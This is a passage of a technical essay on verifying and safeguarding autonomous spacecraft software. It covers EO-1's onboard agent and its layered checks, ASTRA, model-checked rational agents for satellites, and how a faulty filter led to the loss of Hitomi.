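The planner and the executive could also share a wrong rule, because JPL generated some of the executive's checks automatically from the planner's model. Cichy, Chien and colleagues, in *Validating the Autonomous EO-1 Science Agent*, present this as a way to keep the two consistent. In their example, the planner's rule and the generated check both require Hyperion's cover to be closed during a calibration, but according to the text and the code comments it must be open. This may only be a slip in the description, but comparing the rule with the check would not reveal which version is right, because the two agree.

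Chien and colleagues call the fault protection independent, and it was more independent than the other layers because engineers had written and tested it before ASE existed. But the agent's modellers consulted the fault protection's list of monitors when they wrote their own rules, so a hazard missing from that list might be missing from every layer. Operators also disabled the fault protection's Sun check at least once.

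The checks against overheating were more independent of each other. Hyperion could stay on for at most 19 minutes, and the executive switched it off if it ran too long. Fault protection also monitored the instrument's temperature, a check that would still have worked if the time limit in the agent's model had been wrong.

### Where the rules came from

EO-1 had already been flying for about three years, which gave the modellers an advantage over the builders of a new spacecraft. They studied reports of past observations to learn which activities each one required, and took the limits on those activities from the operations manual, the operators' timing spreadsheets and the fault protection documents.

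They then had the planner produce commands for observations that the satellite had already made, and compared them with the commands the ground team had sent. If two commands were in a different order, the modellers might have overlooked a constraint. They also replayed recorded telemetry to a ground copy of the agent to check that its predictions matched what had happened in orbit. EO-1's engineers and operators reviewed each version of the models.

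Specialists in subsystems such as navigation, power and the recorder then listed the ways the agent's commands could harm the satellite. For each hazard, the team considered safeguards at all four levels and added every one that took reasonable effort.

### Tests with and without the planner's model

Each test case set 22 variables for the satellite's state and 16 for the agent's goals. Even with only two possible values for each variable, there would be 2³⁸, or about 275 billion, combinations. Cichy and colleagues describe a smaller selection of tests. Some followed a normal series of observations and downlinks. Others used random values, mostly from the range that engineers considered acceptable, or changed the simulated satellite's state without warning during a run.

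NASA JPL also planned to cover all pairs of values in fewer than 100 tests, using the method that had missed Remote Agent planner failures that depended on a combination of three values.

Before a version of the agent could fly, it had to run without an identified failure for a simulated year on workstations, a month on computers with the flight operating system and a week on copies of EO-1's processor. On the faster machines, a simulator checked the agent's activities against the constraints in the planner's model, so it could not reveal errors in the model itself.

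The team therefore wrote a separate safety monitor that used neither the planner's model nor the executive's. It checked the actual commands against the constraints from the safety review. The monitor could find rules the modellers had written incorrectly, but not hazards the reviewers had overlooked.

### Handing over authority in steps

The agent took over the satellite's work gradually:

| Date | New step in orbit |
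|---|---|
| March 2003 | The software looks for clouds in images |
| May 2003 | The executive sends commands through the bridge |
| July 2003 | The executive carries out plans that the planner made on the ground |
| October 2003 | The onboard planner operates Hyperion's covers, takes a calibration image and sends it down |
| January 2004 | The agent plans and takes images of targets on the ground |
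| March 2004 | The agent chooses a second target after analysing the first image |
| September 2004 | The agent operates for 100 hours |
| January 2005 | The agent runs continuously |

In the early tests, operators loaded the software a few days ahead, let it command the satellite for a limited period and then restarted the recorder with its original software. The first attempt to take a picture, on 19 November 2003, overloaded the processor and forced it to reset. The next attempt succeeded seven weeks later.

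The team was also careful with irreversible actions. When testing whether the agent would delete cloudy images, the team replaced the deletion with a dummy activity, as in shadow mode, so that people could still see the image and judge the agent's decision.

JPL declared the experiment validated in May 2004, after five successes in each of four tasks. Failures between those successes did not count against the agent. In the spring of 2004 it failed to retarget after a completely cloudy image, and it stopped twice, once because a task timed out early and once because the recorder's processor reset. The 20 successes therefore showed that the agent could do the tasks but not how often it would succeed.

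### What went wrong in operation

NASA JPL counted about 25 anomalies in the 22 months to July 2005, and the mission lost images in four of them. Most anomalies came from errors in the models of the satellite, and they usually increased with new software releases. Tran and colleagues describe four incidents in detail.

On 1 April 2004, the agent photographed Prudhoe Bay in Alaska and extracted the bands it needed for analysis. The extraction worked, but a bug in the flight software's time code caused the executive to treat it as a failure. Two analyses depended on the extracted bands. The planner had already committed to the first, so the executive had to block it, and the planner removed the second from the schedule. Operators noticed the warnings at the next contact and found the cause in the logs. Tran and colleagues conclude that the layers ensured the agent's safety. The executive did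 stop a command that the planner was too slow to withdraw, but that command was harmless.

On 15 July 2004, the executive blocked a downlink of images. Its model required the transceiver (the radio unit) to have the right voltage and current before it was switched on, although the readings were only valid afterwards. Another check usefully blocked the next command, which would have erased the recorder before the downlink had finished. Operators started the downlink by hand, and JPL removed the faulty rule. Tests had missed it because the testbed had no transceiver and always simulated the readings of one that was on.

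On 31 January 2005, operators switched the transceiver on by hand for an unscheduled contact. The planner's model did not allow the transceiver to be switched to a state it was already in. The next scheduled contact included a command to switch it on, so the planner found a conflict and deleted the contact. The operators later switched the transceiver off, which removed the conflict, but the planner did not restore the contact because adding one so close to its start was risky. JPL removed the transceiver rule too, after deciding that this posed no risk to the satellite.

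On 26 February 2005, the executive closed a cover on the Land Imager but missed the confirmation because the processor was so busy, so it sent the command again. This was safe because closing a closed cover changes nothing. A retry would be more dangerous with a command that should run only once, such as a short thruster burn. Tran and colleagues suggest confirming such actions with two separate readings.

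None of these incidents shows a layer stopping a dangerous command. Two were false reports of failure, and the other two came from rules that were too strict. Livingstone 2 would not have helped, because it was not running at the time and did not model the agent's own software.

The team also left out several of the executive's checks for time-critical commands, because telemetry sometimes arrived too slowly to verify each step. The diagram of layers does not show this gap. NASA JPL acknowledges that the executive then worked like an ordinary stored sequence and could no longer ensure that commands were safe. For those commands, safety depended more heavily on the planner and on fault protection.

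People could reconstruct the planner's decisions afterwards, within limits. Its telemetry packet had room for 248 bytes and recorded which conflict the planner had chosen and how it had changed the plan. To see the alternatives, operators had to request log files. To replay a decision on the ground, engineers also had to assume that their copy of the planner had started in the same state as the one in orbit.

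### Operating record and savings

By August 2005 the agent had taken more than 3,000 images. Four anomalies had caused images to be lost, roughly one anomaly for every 750 images taken. These are the developers' own figures, and they cover less than two years of a much longer run. NASA JPL's *Autonomous Sciencecraft and Sensorweb* describes "over a dozen years" of autonomous operations. The satellite stopped work because it had run out of fuel, and operators powered it down on 30 March 2017, according to NASA's *The Little Satellite That Could*.

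EO-1's annual operating cost fell from $3.6 million in the 2005 financial year to $1.6 million in 2006. NASA JPL attributes about $1 million of the reduction to ASE. That estimate came from Dan Mandl, EO-1's mission manager at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, who also co-wrote papers with the agent's developers. He was well placed to know the costs, but nobody outside the project appears to have checked the attribution.

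JPL's larger claims are less convincing. It reports that ASE increased the science return per downlink more than a hundredfold, because the agent reduced 97,350 megabytes of images to 837. This measures how much data the agent left out, not the value of what remained. JPL also estimates potential savings of $113 million over five years, but only $5 million of that is lower operating costs, and the other $108 million comes from assuming that the agent made the science ten times as valuable, at $1,000 per image.

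### ASTRA on LizzieSat-1

NASA's Stennis Space Center built ASTRA, a more recent agent with far more computing power and much less authority. It reached orbit in March 2024 as a payload on LizzieSat-1, a 100 kg satellite that Sidus Space built and operates. ASTRA had its own processor and exchanged messages with the flight computer through a software bridge.

*ASTRA* (Underwood, Figueroa and colleagues, 2025) describes two versions of the system. Version 1.0 received the satellite's telemetry and reported its own status. After deployment, its applications ran in a strict monitoring-only mode. Version 2.0 was designed to manage electrical power. It would forecast the battery's charge from the satellite's loads and needs. If the forecast fell below a set limit, it would choose low-priority units and command the flight computer to cut their power.

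The agent's limit had to be above the satellite's own operational minimum of 27.9 volts so that the agent would act while some margin remained. Remote Agent's designers had staggered their thresholds for a similar reason. ASTRA also needed permission from Sidus's mission operations director before it could issue any commands.

Underwood and colleagues say that the flight "successfully validated" ASTRA's autonomy, but their results support a narrower claim. The primary objectives were to activate the payload within 60 days of switching it on and to update its software in orbit within six months of activation. Commanding the satellite was a secondary objective, and missing it would not have counted as mission failure. The team tested version 2.0 on a ground copy of the hardware. They report no case of ASTRA switching off a unit in orbit or detecting a real fault, and they give no false-alarm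 rate.

NASA's software assurance staff classified ASTRA version 1.0 as not safety-critical and planned to reassess later versions. That makes sense, because an agent that only monitors can do little harm. Underwood and colleagues also argue that their design adds no new risks, since proven flight software can always operate the satellite when caution is required. This argument is persuasive for monitoring but not for power management. If ASTRA switched off the wrong unit, a person or another system would have to notice before the proven software could take over. The paper describes no separate check on each power command.

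### How far limits can make up for an unreliable agent

The argument for layered limits is that a small set of limits is easier to test thoroughly than an agent. If the limits keep the spacecraft safe whatever the agent does, the agent's mistakes can lose only time and data. ASE's developers tested the software on this basis. Cichy and colleagues call a missed observation an "unfortunate although tolerable failure", unlike endangering the satellite.

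The strength of this argument depends on how often the limits fail together. In an invented example, each check misses one dangerous command in 100. In one case the checks fail independently. In the other, a tenth of each check's misses come from a mistake that all the checks share:

| Number of checks | Missed commands, independent | Missed commands, shared mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
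| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 925 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 1 in 1,000 |

When the checks all share a mistake, a third check adds almost nothing. Removing the mistake or adding a check that does not share it would help far more.

ASE's generated checks were worse than this at catching modelling errors, which were the most common cause of ASE's anomalies. If the planner issued a dangerous command because its model lacked a rule, a check generated from the same model would lack the rule too and would miss the command every time. The generated checks were still useful against bugs in the planning program and outdated predictions. JPL's separately written safety monitor would have been a better guard against modelling errors, but the team used it only in ground tests.

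The outer layers also have to detect the harm, but an agent can do damage without crossing any of fault protection's thresholds. It could delete the only picture of an eruption, or wear out a mechanism through a long series of permitted commands. Tran and colleagues concede that EO-1's fault protection was not foolproof, so they tried to avoid relying on it.

Limits can block a bad command but can't replace it with a good one. This is rarely a problem for an observation schedule, because a satellite that does nothing for an hour is usually safe. But when a fault is getting worse, blocking the wrong repair leaves the fault in place. Layered safeguards therefore justify trusting a fault-handling agent only if safe mode, or some other prepared response, can deal with the fault in the time that remains.

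### What carries over to deep space

Chien and colleagues say that ASE is directly relevant to many deep-space missions, and they mainly discuss its onboard image analysis. The claim is reasonable for image analysis, since the software could look for dust devils on Mars much as it looked for lava on Earth. JPL planned to adapt the image analysis for the Mars Odyssey orbiter, but the orbiter's computer was too weak to run the planner and the executive.

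The safeguards depended more on EO-1 being near Earth. It had five to eight contacts a day, each lasting ten minutes, so operators soon noticed warnings and could start a failed downlink themselves. Some deep-space missions have at most one contact a week. If a planner on such a mission deleted a contact, as ASE's did in January 2005, operators might be unable to supervise the agent or switch it off for a week. A deep-space version should therefore have some contacts that the planner cannot remove.

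The developers also had years of EO-1 flight data for building their models, and they could repeat each step of the handover until it worked. A probe on a long cruise could collect similar data and follow a similar sequence for routine tasks. This approach would not work for an orbit insertion, which happens once and allows no retry after a failed first attempt like the one in November 2003.

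## Rational agents for satellites and the proof of their decisions

ASE's developers added checks that could stop a dangerous command from their agent. Another approach is to prove that the agent's decisions will be right. Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher and Alexei Lisitsa at the University of Liverpool and Nicholas Lincoln and Sandor Veres at the University of Southampton tried this for satellites in a three-and-a-half-year project that began in December 2008. They wrote the decision-making software as a rational agent, a program that chooses its actions based on explicit beliefs, goals and intentions, and then examined its choices with a model checker.

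In *Satellite Control Using Rational Agent Programming*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2010) explain why they did not simply extend the satellite's control system. A feedback controller compares the satellite's measured state with the desired one and makes small corrections. This works well on a smooth path, but a burst fuel line requires a sudden change, such as switching valves and then using different control equations. Engineers often program such changes as a tree or graph of situations, which becomes unwieldy and repeats code in several branches. A neural network could be more compact, but engineers would struggle to tell why it acted as it did.

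### Beliefs, goals and plans

The group used Gwendolen, a programming language based on the belief-desire-intention (BDI) model. A belief is a statement that the program currently treats as true, such as "thruster x is broken", and may be false. A desire, or goal, is a state that the agent is supposed to bring about. An intention is a goal that the agent is actively pursuing with a plan it has selected. These are technical terms, so an agent "believes" that a thruster is broken if that statement is among its stored beliefs or follows from them.

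Engineers write the plans in advance. Each plan has a trigger, usually a new belief or goal, a guard that lists the conditions under which the plan applies, and a body of steps. The agent repeats the following cycle:

1. Add new sensor information and messages to the beliefs.
2. Select an intention to work on.
3. If the intention needs a plan, choose one whose trigger matches and whose guard holds.
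4. Carry out the next step, which may change a belief, set a new goal or send a command.

The agent keeps some goals until it believes it has reached them. If a plan ends without reaching the goal, the agent chooses again, and it may choose a different plan because its beliefs have changed.

Such an agent falls between fixed rules and Remote Agent's planner. Engineers can read every plan before launch, and the agent cannot work out a new sequence of activities as Remote Agent could. But it decides in flight which plans apply, and plans can interrupt or follow each other in orders that nobody listed. Engineers therefore cannot tell what the agent will do just by reading the plans one by one.

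### From sensor readings to statements

Plans refer to statements, but sensors produce numbers. "Thruster fuel pressure is 65.3" is useful to a controller, while the agent needs to know whether the thruster works. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, describe an architecture with a separate layer for this translation:

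| Part | Its job |
|---|---|
| Physical engine | Runs the feedback controller and operates the hardware |
| Continuous engine | Performs calculations, such as finding a path to a given position |
| Abstraction engine | Turns numbers into beliefs, and the agent's decisions into detailed commands |
| Reasoning engine | The rational agent, which makes the decisions |

Livingstone's monitors also sorted readings into a few categories, but the abstraction engine can go further and diagnose a component. When it passes on "thruster x is broken", the agent only decides how to respond. All sensor information reaches the agent through the abstraction engine, so the agent cannot check a belief against the reading that produced it.

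### One burst fuel line

The example that Dennis and colleagues verified is a satellite in low Earth orbit whose goal is to hold the middle position in a line of satellites. It has thrusters on three axes, x, y and z, and each thruster has two fuel lines. The abstraction engine adds the belief "X is broken" when the fuel pressure at the output of thruster X falls below 1 (the published code gives no unit). The agent considers X repairable as long as X is using line 1, because it can still switch to line 2. Put into plain English, three of its plans are:

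| Trigger | Guard | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| New belief: X is broken | X is repairable, and the agent has neither fixed X already nor aborted | Carries out the repair |
| New belief: X is broken | X is not repairable, and the agent has not aborted | Aborts the manoeuvre |
| The belief that X is broken disappears | None | Adds the belief that X is fixed |

Suppose line 1 of thruster x bursts and the output pressure drops to 0.2:

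1. The abstraction engine adds "x is broken" to the beliefs it shares with the agent.
2. This triggers the first two plans. Thruster x is on line 1, so it is repairable and only the repair plan's guard holds.
3. The agent sends the command to change the fuel line of x.
4. The abstraction engine translates the command into settings for several valves and records that x now uses line 2. It waits for the change to take effect and then removes "x is broken".
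5. The agent adds "x is fixed". Its goal of holding the middle position is still in force, so it chooses a plan to continue moving there.

In step 4, the abstraction engine removes the belief "x is broken" because the wait is over, without checking the pressure. If the pressure is still low, the next reading restores the belief. By then x is on line 2, so it is no longer repairable and the agent aborts. It drops its goal, informs the formation's lead satellite and switches off its thrusters.

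The published rule also reacts to a single low reading, which ECSS forbids. Unless the physical engine filters the readings first, one corrupted value could make the agent switch away from a healthy fuel line, and the published code has no command for switching back to line 1. A persistence count would be easy to add. The group did not model check the abstraction engine, so the group's proofs could not have exposed the problem.

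### Checking the program itself

The Liverpool group used AJPF, an extension of a later version of Java PathFinder, to avoid the weeks of hand modelling that the 1997 study of Remote Agent needed. AJPF runs the agent program itself on a special virtual machine, which can back up to an earlier point and try another possibility. Engineers therefore don't have to check that a separate model of the agent matches the code.

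They state the properties they want in temporal logic, with operators for the contents of the agent's mind:

| Operator | Meaning |
|---|---|
| B f | The agent believes f |
| G f | The agent has the goal f |
| I f | The agent intends f, meaning that f is a goal and the agent has selected a plan for it |
| A f | The last action that changed the environment was f, and this agent performed it |
| P f | f is true in the environment in which the program runs |

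As before, □ means "always" and ◇ means "eventually". Fisher, Dennis and Webster, in *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, give this property of a satellite that is supposed to stay on a path:

□ (B ¬on_path ⇒ ◇ I on_path)

Whenever the satellite believes it has left its path, it will eventually intend to return. This property does not require the satellite to notice that it has left or to succeed in getting back.

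The researchers also built an environment for the agent to react to. It can supply any combination of a chosen set of inputs, but it doesn't simulate the physics of an orbit. To find the possible inputs, they searched the abstraction engine's code for every belief it could add or remove. Each time the agent acts, the environment picks a set of these beliefs at random. AJPF follows every possible pick, so the check covers all the combinations.

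Many of these combinations would be rare or impossible in orbit, but the check exposed mistakes that simulation and testing had missed. For example, the agent lacked suitable plans for a thruster that broke after the agent had aborted, and for a thruster that appeared broken again after the agent had repaired it. Fisher and colleagues discovered another bug when a proof failed. If the satellite was ordered elsewhere while returning to its path, the agent could try to go to both places at once.

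The environment used in the check also has gaps. To limit the number of states, Dennis and colleagues treated the agent's reasoning as instantaneous and let the inputs change only when the agent acted. The check therefore doesn't cover inputs that arrive partway through the agent's reasoning. This matters because the deadlock on Deep Space 1 occurred when an event arrived between two steps of a program. The researchers also selected the inputs by hand, and they wanted to automate the selection so that nobody could overlook one.

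### A verified property of the satellite

For the satellite with the burst fuel line, Dennis and colleagues verified the following property:

PlanningSucceeds(middle) ∧ PlanExecutionSucceeds(middle) ∧ ChangingLineSucceeds(x) ∧ NoIrreparableBreaks(x) ⇒ ◇ B maintaining(middle)

In words, if four assumptions hold, the agent will eventually believe that it is maintaining the middle position. The assumptions are:

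- Whenever the agent asks for a path to the middle position, it eventually believes it has one.
- Whenever it carries out that path, it eventually believes it has arrived.
- Whenever it changes the fuel line of x, it eventually no longer believes that x is broken.
- If it believes that x is broken, it never goes on to believe that it has aborted because of a thruster failure.

The third assumption, for example, is short for

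□ (A change_line(x) ⇒ ◇ ¬B broken(x))

The check covered 2,890 states and took a little over seven minutes on a 2.8 GHz laptop. Other checks of the same design show how the time grew:

| What the agent will eventually believe, under stated assumptions | Thrusters that may break | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is maintaining its position | None | 33 | 10 s |
| It is maintaining its position | x | 2,890 | 7 min 19 s |
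| It is maintaining its position, or a thruster is broken | x, y and z | 16,609 | 1 h 18 min 42 s |
| Four satellites have changed from a square to a line (the leader's belief) | None | 3,333 | 1 h 5 min 21 s |

The formula for the fourth assumption describes the agent's beliefs and behaviour, although its name suggests a fact about the hardware. It excludes every run in which the agent aborts after a thruster failure, and aborting is the agent's own decision. If a faulty plan made the agent abort at the first repairable break, that run would violate the assumption and so would not count against the property. A stronger property would assume only that x breaks at most once and that the new fuel line works, and would require AJPF to prove that the agent does not abort.

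### Simulation and laboratory tests

The group first tested the software on a simulated satellite in geostationary orbit. In 2010, Dennis and colleagues reported that the satellite had recovered and held its position while dealing with short circuits, losses of thrust and burst fuel lines in its thrusters. The group then simulated several satellites in low Earth orbit, using a program the developers called a "gremlin" to cause hardware failures at chosen moments.

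In *Agent Control of Cooperating Satellites*, Lincoln, Veres and colleagues applied the software to a simulated mission to the Trojan asteroids, which share Jupiter's orbit and are too far away for people on Earth to steer a satellite among them. Four satellites divided up the target asteroids, travelled to them and corrected any thruster malfunctions. When a satellite needed an instrument it didn't have, it summoned the nearest satellite that carried one. In the simulation, messages always arrived, although the planned mission would have had to cope with asteroids blocking the radio link.

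The group also ran the software on satellite models in a laboratory at Southampton, where the models could move and turn in five of the six ways a free satellite can. Testers pushed the models off course by hand to see whether they would correct their path. This tested the agent's response to a real disturbance, but not whether it could recognise a real burst fuel line.

The University of Liverpool's project summary, *Engineering Autonomous Space Software*, lists simulations and ground tests but no flight. None of these accounts gives the number of test runs or the success rate, so the tests show what the agent could do but not how reliably.

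### When a belief is false

A traditional safety proof tries to establish □ ¬bad, meaning that nothing bad ever happens. Fisher and colleagues replace this with a statement about the agent, □ B ¬bad, meaning that the agent always believes that nothing bad is happening. They add a rule for its choices:

B (φ ⇒ ◇ bad) ⇒ □ ¬I φ

If the agent believes that achieving φ will eventually lead to something bad, it never intends φ.

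They offer two reasons for this change. The first is that nobody can model the real world precisely, so any proof about what will happen depends on a simplification, and the reader may not know what that simplification leaves out. The second is that we judge people in a similar way. We accept that a pilot acted safely if she considered all the information she had and competently made the safest choice. Aircraft certification usually assumes that pilots will try to preserve safety, and a proof could replace that assumption for an agent.

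A failed sensor shows how little such a proof may guarantee. In this invented case, thruster x and both its fuel lines are healthy, but the sensor for its output pressure has failed and always reads 0. The agent follows its published plans:

| Agent's belief | Agent's choice | Actual situation |
|---|---|---|
| x is broken, because the pressure is 0 | Switches x to line 2, because x is on line 1 | x was working on line 1 |
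| x is fixed, because the wait is over | Returns to its goal of holding the middle position | x works on line 2, as it did on line 1 |
| x is broken again, because the pressure is still 0 | Aborts, because x has no other line to use | x is still working |
| It has aborted | Leaves the formation and switches off its thrusters | A satellite that could have continued has stopped |

Each choice is correct given the agent's beliefs, and the verified property remains true, but it doesn't cover this run because the abort violates one of its assumptions. The assumption about changing the fuel line doesn't help detect the problem because it requires only that the agent stop believing x is broken. The abstraction engine removes that belief after the wait even if the pressure reading has not changed.

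The opposite failure may be worse. Suppose line 1 bursts but the sensor is stuck at a normal pressure. The agent never believes that x is broken, so it never switches to line 2. Escaping fuel pushes the satellite off its path. The agent detects this from its position readings and forms the intention to return, as the property from Fisher and colleagues requires. It may then keep trying to return with a leaking thruster until the fuel runs out. False beliefs also contributed to the loss of real spacecraft, including the Hitomi telescope.

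Fisher and colleagues accept that an agent can act properly and still cause harm. They separate the question of whether the agent chooses correctly, given its beliefs, from how accurate and reliable those beliefs are, and the proof covers only the first question. This is useful after an accident, because investigators who trust the proof can concentrate on the sensors, the abstraction engine and the physical effects of the agent's actions.

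However, an agent that knows less can meet their standard more easily. An agent with no belief about the danger of venting fuel can never knowingly choose that danger, so it would pass the check. The proof also falls short of the comparison with pilots. We would not consider a pilot competent if she trusted one gauge when several others contradicted it, but the published agent has no plan for doubting a reading.

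The satellite's own data could have supported such doubt. The abstraction engine also receives the pressures in both incoming fuel lines and the thruster's current and voltage. Lincoln and colleagues add a comparison of the thrust the controller requested with the satellite's actual response. A thruster that still pushes the satellite as commanded is probably not broken, whatever one pressure sensor reads. Livingstone could weigh a failed sensor against a failed device in this way, so such a diagnosis program would be a natural source of beliefs for a rational agent. The diagnosis could still be wrong, but a single faulty sensor would be less likely to mislead the agent.

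### Adding the sensors and the physics

The group addresses the problem of false beliefs by verifying the rest of the system separately and combining the results. If AJPF shows that the agent has property φ whenever assumption ψ holds, and engineers establish ψ by other means, then φ holds for the agent and the hardware together.

Dennis and colleagues demonstrate this with a simulated rescue robot that searches a grid of nine squares for a buried person. AJPF proved that if the robot never believes it sees a human, it will eventually believe it has visited every square. The researchers then assumed that the sensors and motors work correctly and that the person does not move. From AJPF's result and these assumptions, another program proved that the robot would actually find the person. The proof fails if the person can move, because the robot could search each square just before the person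 arrives there.

For the satellite, the corresponding assumption is that it really is in the middle position whenever it believes it is. Engineers would have to support this by analysing and testing its navigation sensors. They could analyse the path planner mathematically and test the valves on the ground. This approach lets everyone see what the final claim depends on, whereas assumptions inside a large simulation are easy to miss.

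A proof about an agent's decisions can be combined with a proof about physics, as in the example of a car with adaptive cruise control. Other researchers had already proved that a car avoids collisions if it accelerates only when it is a safe distance behind the car in front. Dennis and colleagues wrote an agent that tries to reach the speed limit, and used AJPF to prove that it accelerates only when it believes the distance is safe. Together, the two proofs show that the car avoids collisions, provided the software calculates the safe distance correctly, which remains an assumption.

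The proof also assumes that the agent's beliefs are always correct and its actions always work, which real hardware can't guarantee. Dennis and colleagues concede that probably no one can guarantee a plan will always succeed, and they wanted to add probabilities. Suppose that in a thruster fault the agent's beliefs are right 99% of the time and the repair independently works 95% of the time. Both assumptions then hold in about 94% of cases, and the proof doesn't cover the other 6%. An engineer deciding whether to allow the repair would need to know what happens in those cases, particularly if an abort could endanger the mission.

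In later work, Cardoso, Farrell and colleagues, in *Verification for space robotics*, give each part of a robot an assume-guarantee contract, like those in the design of NASA's Gateway station. Cardoso and colleagues apply the idea to a planetary rover with four parts, each of which engineers can check with whatever methods suit it:

| Part | Testing | Testing in simulation | Formal methods |
|---|---|---|---|
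| Vision | Yes | No | No |
| Planner | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent that selects a plan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hardware interface | Yes | Yes | No |

They count nine "yes" entries out of 12 and report a confidence of 75%. This figure measures how many kinds of checks the engineers used, not the probability that the rover will work. The average also hides the weakest part, the vision system, which has only one kind of check even though the rover's choices depend on its information.

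Engineers can also monitor a system while it runs, as NASA's Langley Research Center did with its drones. Cardoso and colleagues wrote a Gwendolen agent for a simulation of the Mars rover Curiosity. The real rover runs different software. They used AJPF to prove that, after the agent commanded a move to any of four points, it would eventually believe it was patrolling there. A separate monitor intercepted messages between parts of the system and blocked commands to turn or drive too fast.

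A monitor could also test the assumptions behind a proof. For example, after the satellite changed its fuel line, a monitor could wait ten seconds, check the pressure and warn the ground that the repair had failed if the pressure had not recovered. But if the monitor used the same broken sensor as the agent, it would report a failed repair on a healthy thruster. It would need a separate source of information, such as the satellite's measured acceleration, just as ASE's layers of checks needed to avoid shared mistakes.

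### Simpler programs and readable reasons

The group argued that agents make complex behaviour easier to program. A plan can refer to "thruster X", so the same plan applies to every thruster. If each of three thrusters can be using line 1, using line 2 or out of action, there are 27 combinations, and a fourth thruster raises that to 81. Adding the fourth thruster would triple the size of a diagram that listed every combination, but the agent's plans for a broken thruster would stay the same.

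This comparison favours the agent, because engineers could also run a small state diagram for each thruster in parallel. The University of Liverpool reports experiments in which programming effort grew more slowly with the agent than with the main alternative, and Lincoln and colleagues call the agent's code significantly shorter. An advantage is plausible for the thruster plans, but its size is hard to judge because neither account gives figures.

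The other claimed benefit is that a rational agent can explain itself. It already uses its beliefs, goals and guards to make each choice, so engineers can record them, which is more informative than a list of commands alone. In the case of the failed sensor, the record would show that the agent switched fuel lines because it believed that x was broken and that x was on line 1.

Such an explanation gives the actual reasons for the choice, since the program has no others. However, it traces the choice back only to the agent's belief. To discover that the sensor had failed, engineers would also need the pressure readings the abstraction engine used, and a distant spacecraft might not have enough radio capacity to send them all. Lincoln and colleagues list transparency among their system's strengths but give no example of an explanation that helped an operator.

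These benefits come with long run times. In the check with three thrusters, the environment had eight possible inputs. If each can be present or absent, there are 256 combinations every time the agent acts, and one more input doubles that number. Dennis and colleagues could not extend the full repair property from thruster x to all three thrusters in a reasonable time, and they described speed as their most urgent problem. AJPF covered about 3.5 states per second in its longest satellite check, while SPIN covered roughly 10,000 per second in 1997. The states are not equivalent, because AJPF executes real program code to produce each one.

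The project looked for ways around this, such as using AJPF to produce a model that faster checkers could examine. That would bring back some of the risk that the model differs from the program, which AJPF was meant to remove, although software would now do the translation.

The other drawback is that people must write every plan and every rule for forming a belief. The example in low Earth orbit covers only a single burst fuel line per thruster. If a short circuit stopped a thruster while the fuel pressure stayed normal, an agent using the published rule would not report the thruster as broken, even though the current and voltage are available. An engineer could add a rule for short circuits and check the agent again, but would first have to think of the fault.

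## Three losses in which onboard fault logic played a part: Hitomi, HAKUTO-R and Lunar Trailblazer

An agent can choose rationally and still cause harm if its beliefs are false. Conventional fault logic, which consists of fixed rules and stored command sequences, can also cause harm when its information is wrong. The Japanese X-ray satellite Hitomi, the Moon lander HAKUTO-R Mission 1 and NASA's lunar orbiter Lunar Trailblazer all used such logic. On each, a protective response relied on wrong information about the spacecraft, and all three were lost.

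### Hitomi and the rotation that did not exist

JAXA, the Japanese space agency, launched Hitomi on 17 February 2016. The 2.7-tonne observatory broke apart on 26 March, before its regular observations had begun. JAXA's *Hitomi Experience Report* (2016) reconstructs what happened from telemetry, simulations and telescope images.

Hitomi calculated its orientation from two kinds of instrument. Gyroscopes measured how fast it was turning, 32 times a second. A star tracker, a camera that recognises star patterns, measured which way it was pointing, four times a second. Gyroscopes have a small, steady error called a bias. A bias of 0.01 degrees per second puts the calculated orientation off by 0.1 degrees after ten seconds, and the error keeps growing. To correct for this, the software used a Kalman filter, which combines the previous state, a model of the system and new measurements into the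 best current estimate (Cantone and Chirkis, 2019, *Safety Considerations With Kalman Filters*). Hitomi's filter compared the gyroscopes with the star tracker, estimated the bias and subtracted it.

After each turn to a new target, a stored command reset the filter. JAXA had set the filter to react strongly at first so that it would settle quickly and leave more time for observing. The estimated bias therefore jumped after each reset and fell as more tracker readings arrived, which had caused no harm before. On 26 March, however, the tracker locked on to the stars at about 04:10 Japanese time, the filter reset, and the tracker then lost its lock. With no readings to correct it, the estimated bias stayed at 21.7 degrees per hour.

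JAXA's best explanation for the lost lock is that the tracker had too few bright stars to use, because it was still on a default setting. The tracker had had problems in 19 other cases since launch, and engineers planned to tune it after 26 March.

Hitomi was not rotating at this point, and its gyroscopes read almost zero. The software subtracted a bias of 21.7 degrees per hour, calculated that the satellite was rotating at about −21.7 degrees per hour, and used the reaction wheels to counter that rotation. This made the satellite rotate at 21.7 degrees per hour, which the gyroscopes measured correctly. The software subtracted the same bias from the new reading, got zero, and calculated that Hitomi was pointing steadily at its target.

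### How the filter shut out a correct sensor

By about 04:14 the star tracker was working again and measuring the true orientation. But the software discarded any tracker reading that differed from its own estimate by more than one degree. JAXA says this rule existed because tracker readings were sometimes noisy and the gyroscopes alone were fairly accurate for a while.

The published figures are enough to work out what the rule did. Suppose the estimate was correct when the tracker lost its lock. From then on, the estimate and the true orientation moved apart by 21.7 degrees per hour, or 0.36 degrees per minute:

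| Time since the tracker lost its lock | Error in the estimate | What the filter does with a correct reading |
|---|---|---|
| 1 min | 0.36° | Uses it to correct the estimate |
| 2 min | 0.72° | Uses it to correct the estimate |
| 2 min 46 s | 1.00° | Reaches the limit |
| 4 min | 1.45° | Rejects it |
| 1 h | 21.7° | Rejects it |
| 5 h 42 min | 124° | Rejects it |

If the tracker had recovered in two and a half minutes, the filter would have accepted its readings and corrected the bias. It took about four minutes, so the filter rejected them. The error kept growing, so each later reading differed even more from the filter's estimate. The last row corresponds to the start of the final radio contact, at 09:52. Telemetry from that contact put the Sun about 123 degrees from the side of the satellite that should have faced it, close to the calculated angle.

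The rule compared the tracker with the estimate, so it could detect a disagreement but not determine which of the two was wrong. Because the tracker supplied 240 readings a minute, a persistence count could have ruled out occasional noise, but the software would have needed a third source of information to rule out a stuck tracker.

Another remedy is to widen the limit while the filter is accepting no readings. If the limit had grown by 0.5 degrees per minute, it would have reached three degrees after four minutes, and the filter would have accepted the tracker's reading despite the 1.45-degree gap. Many Kalman filters do something similar by tying the limit to their calculated uncertainty, which grows while no measurements come in. But a three-degree limit would also let through readings from a faulty tracker that was off by two degrees.

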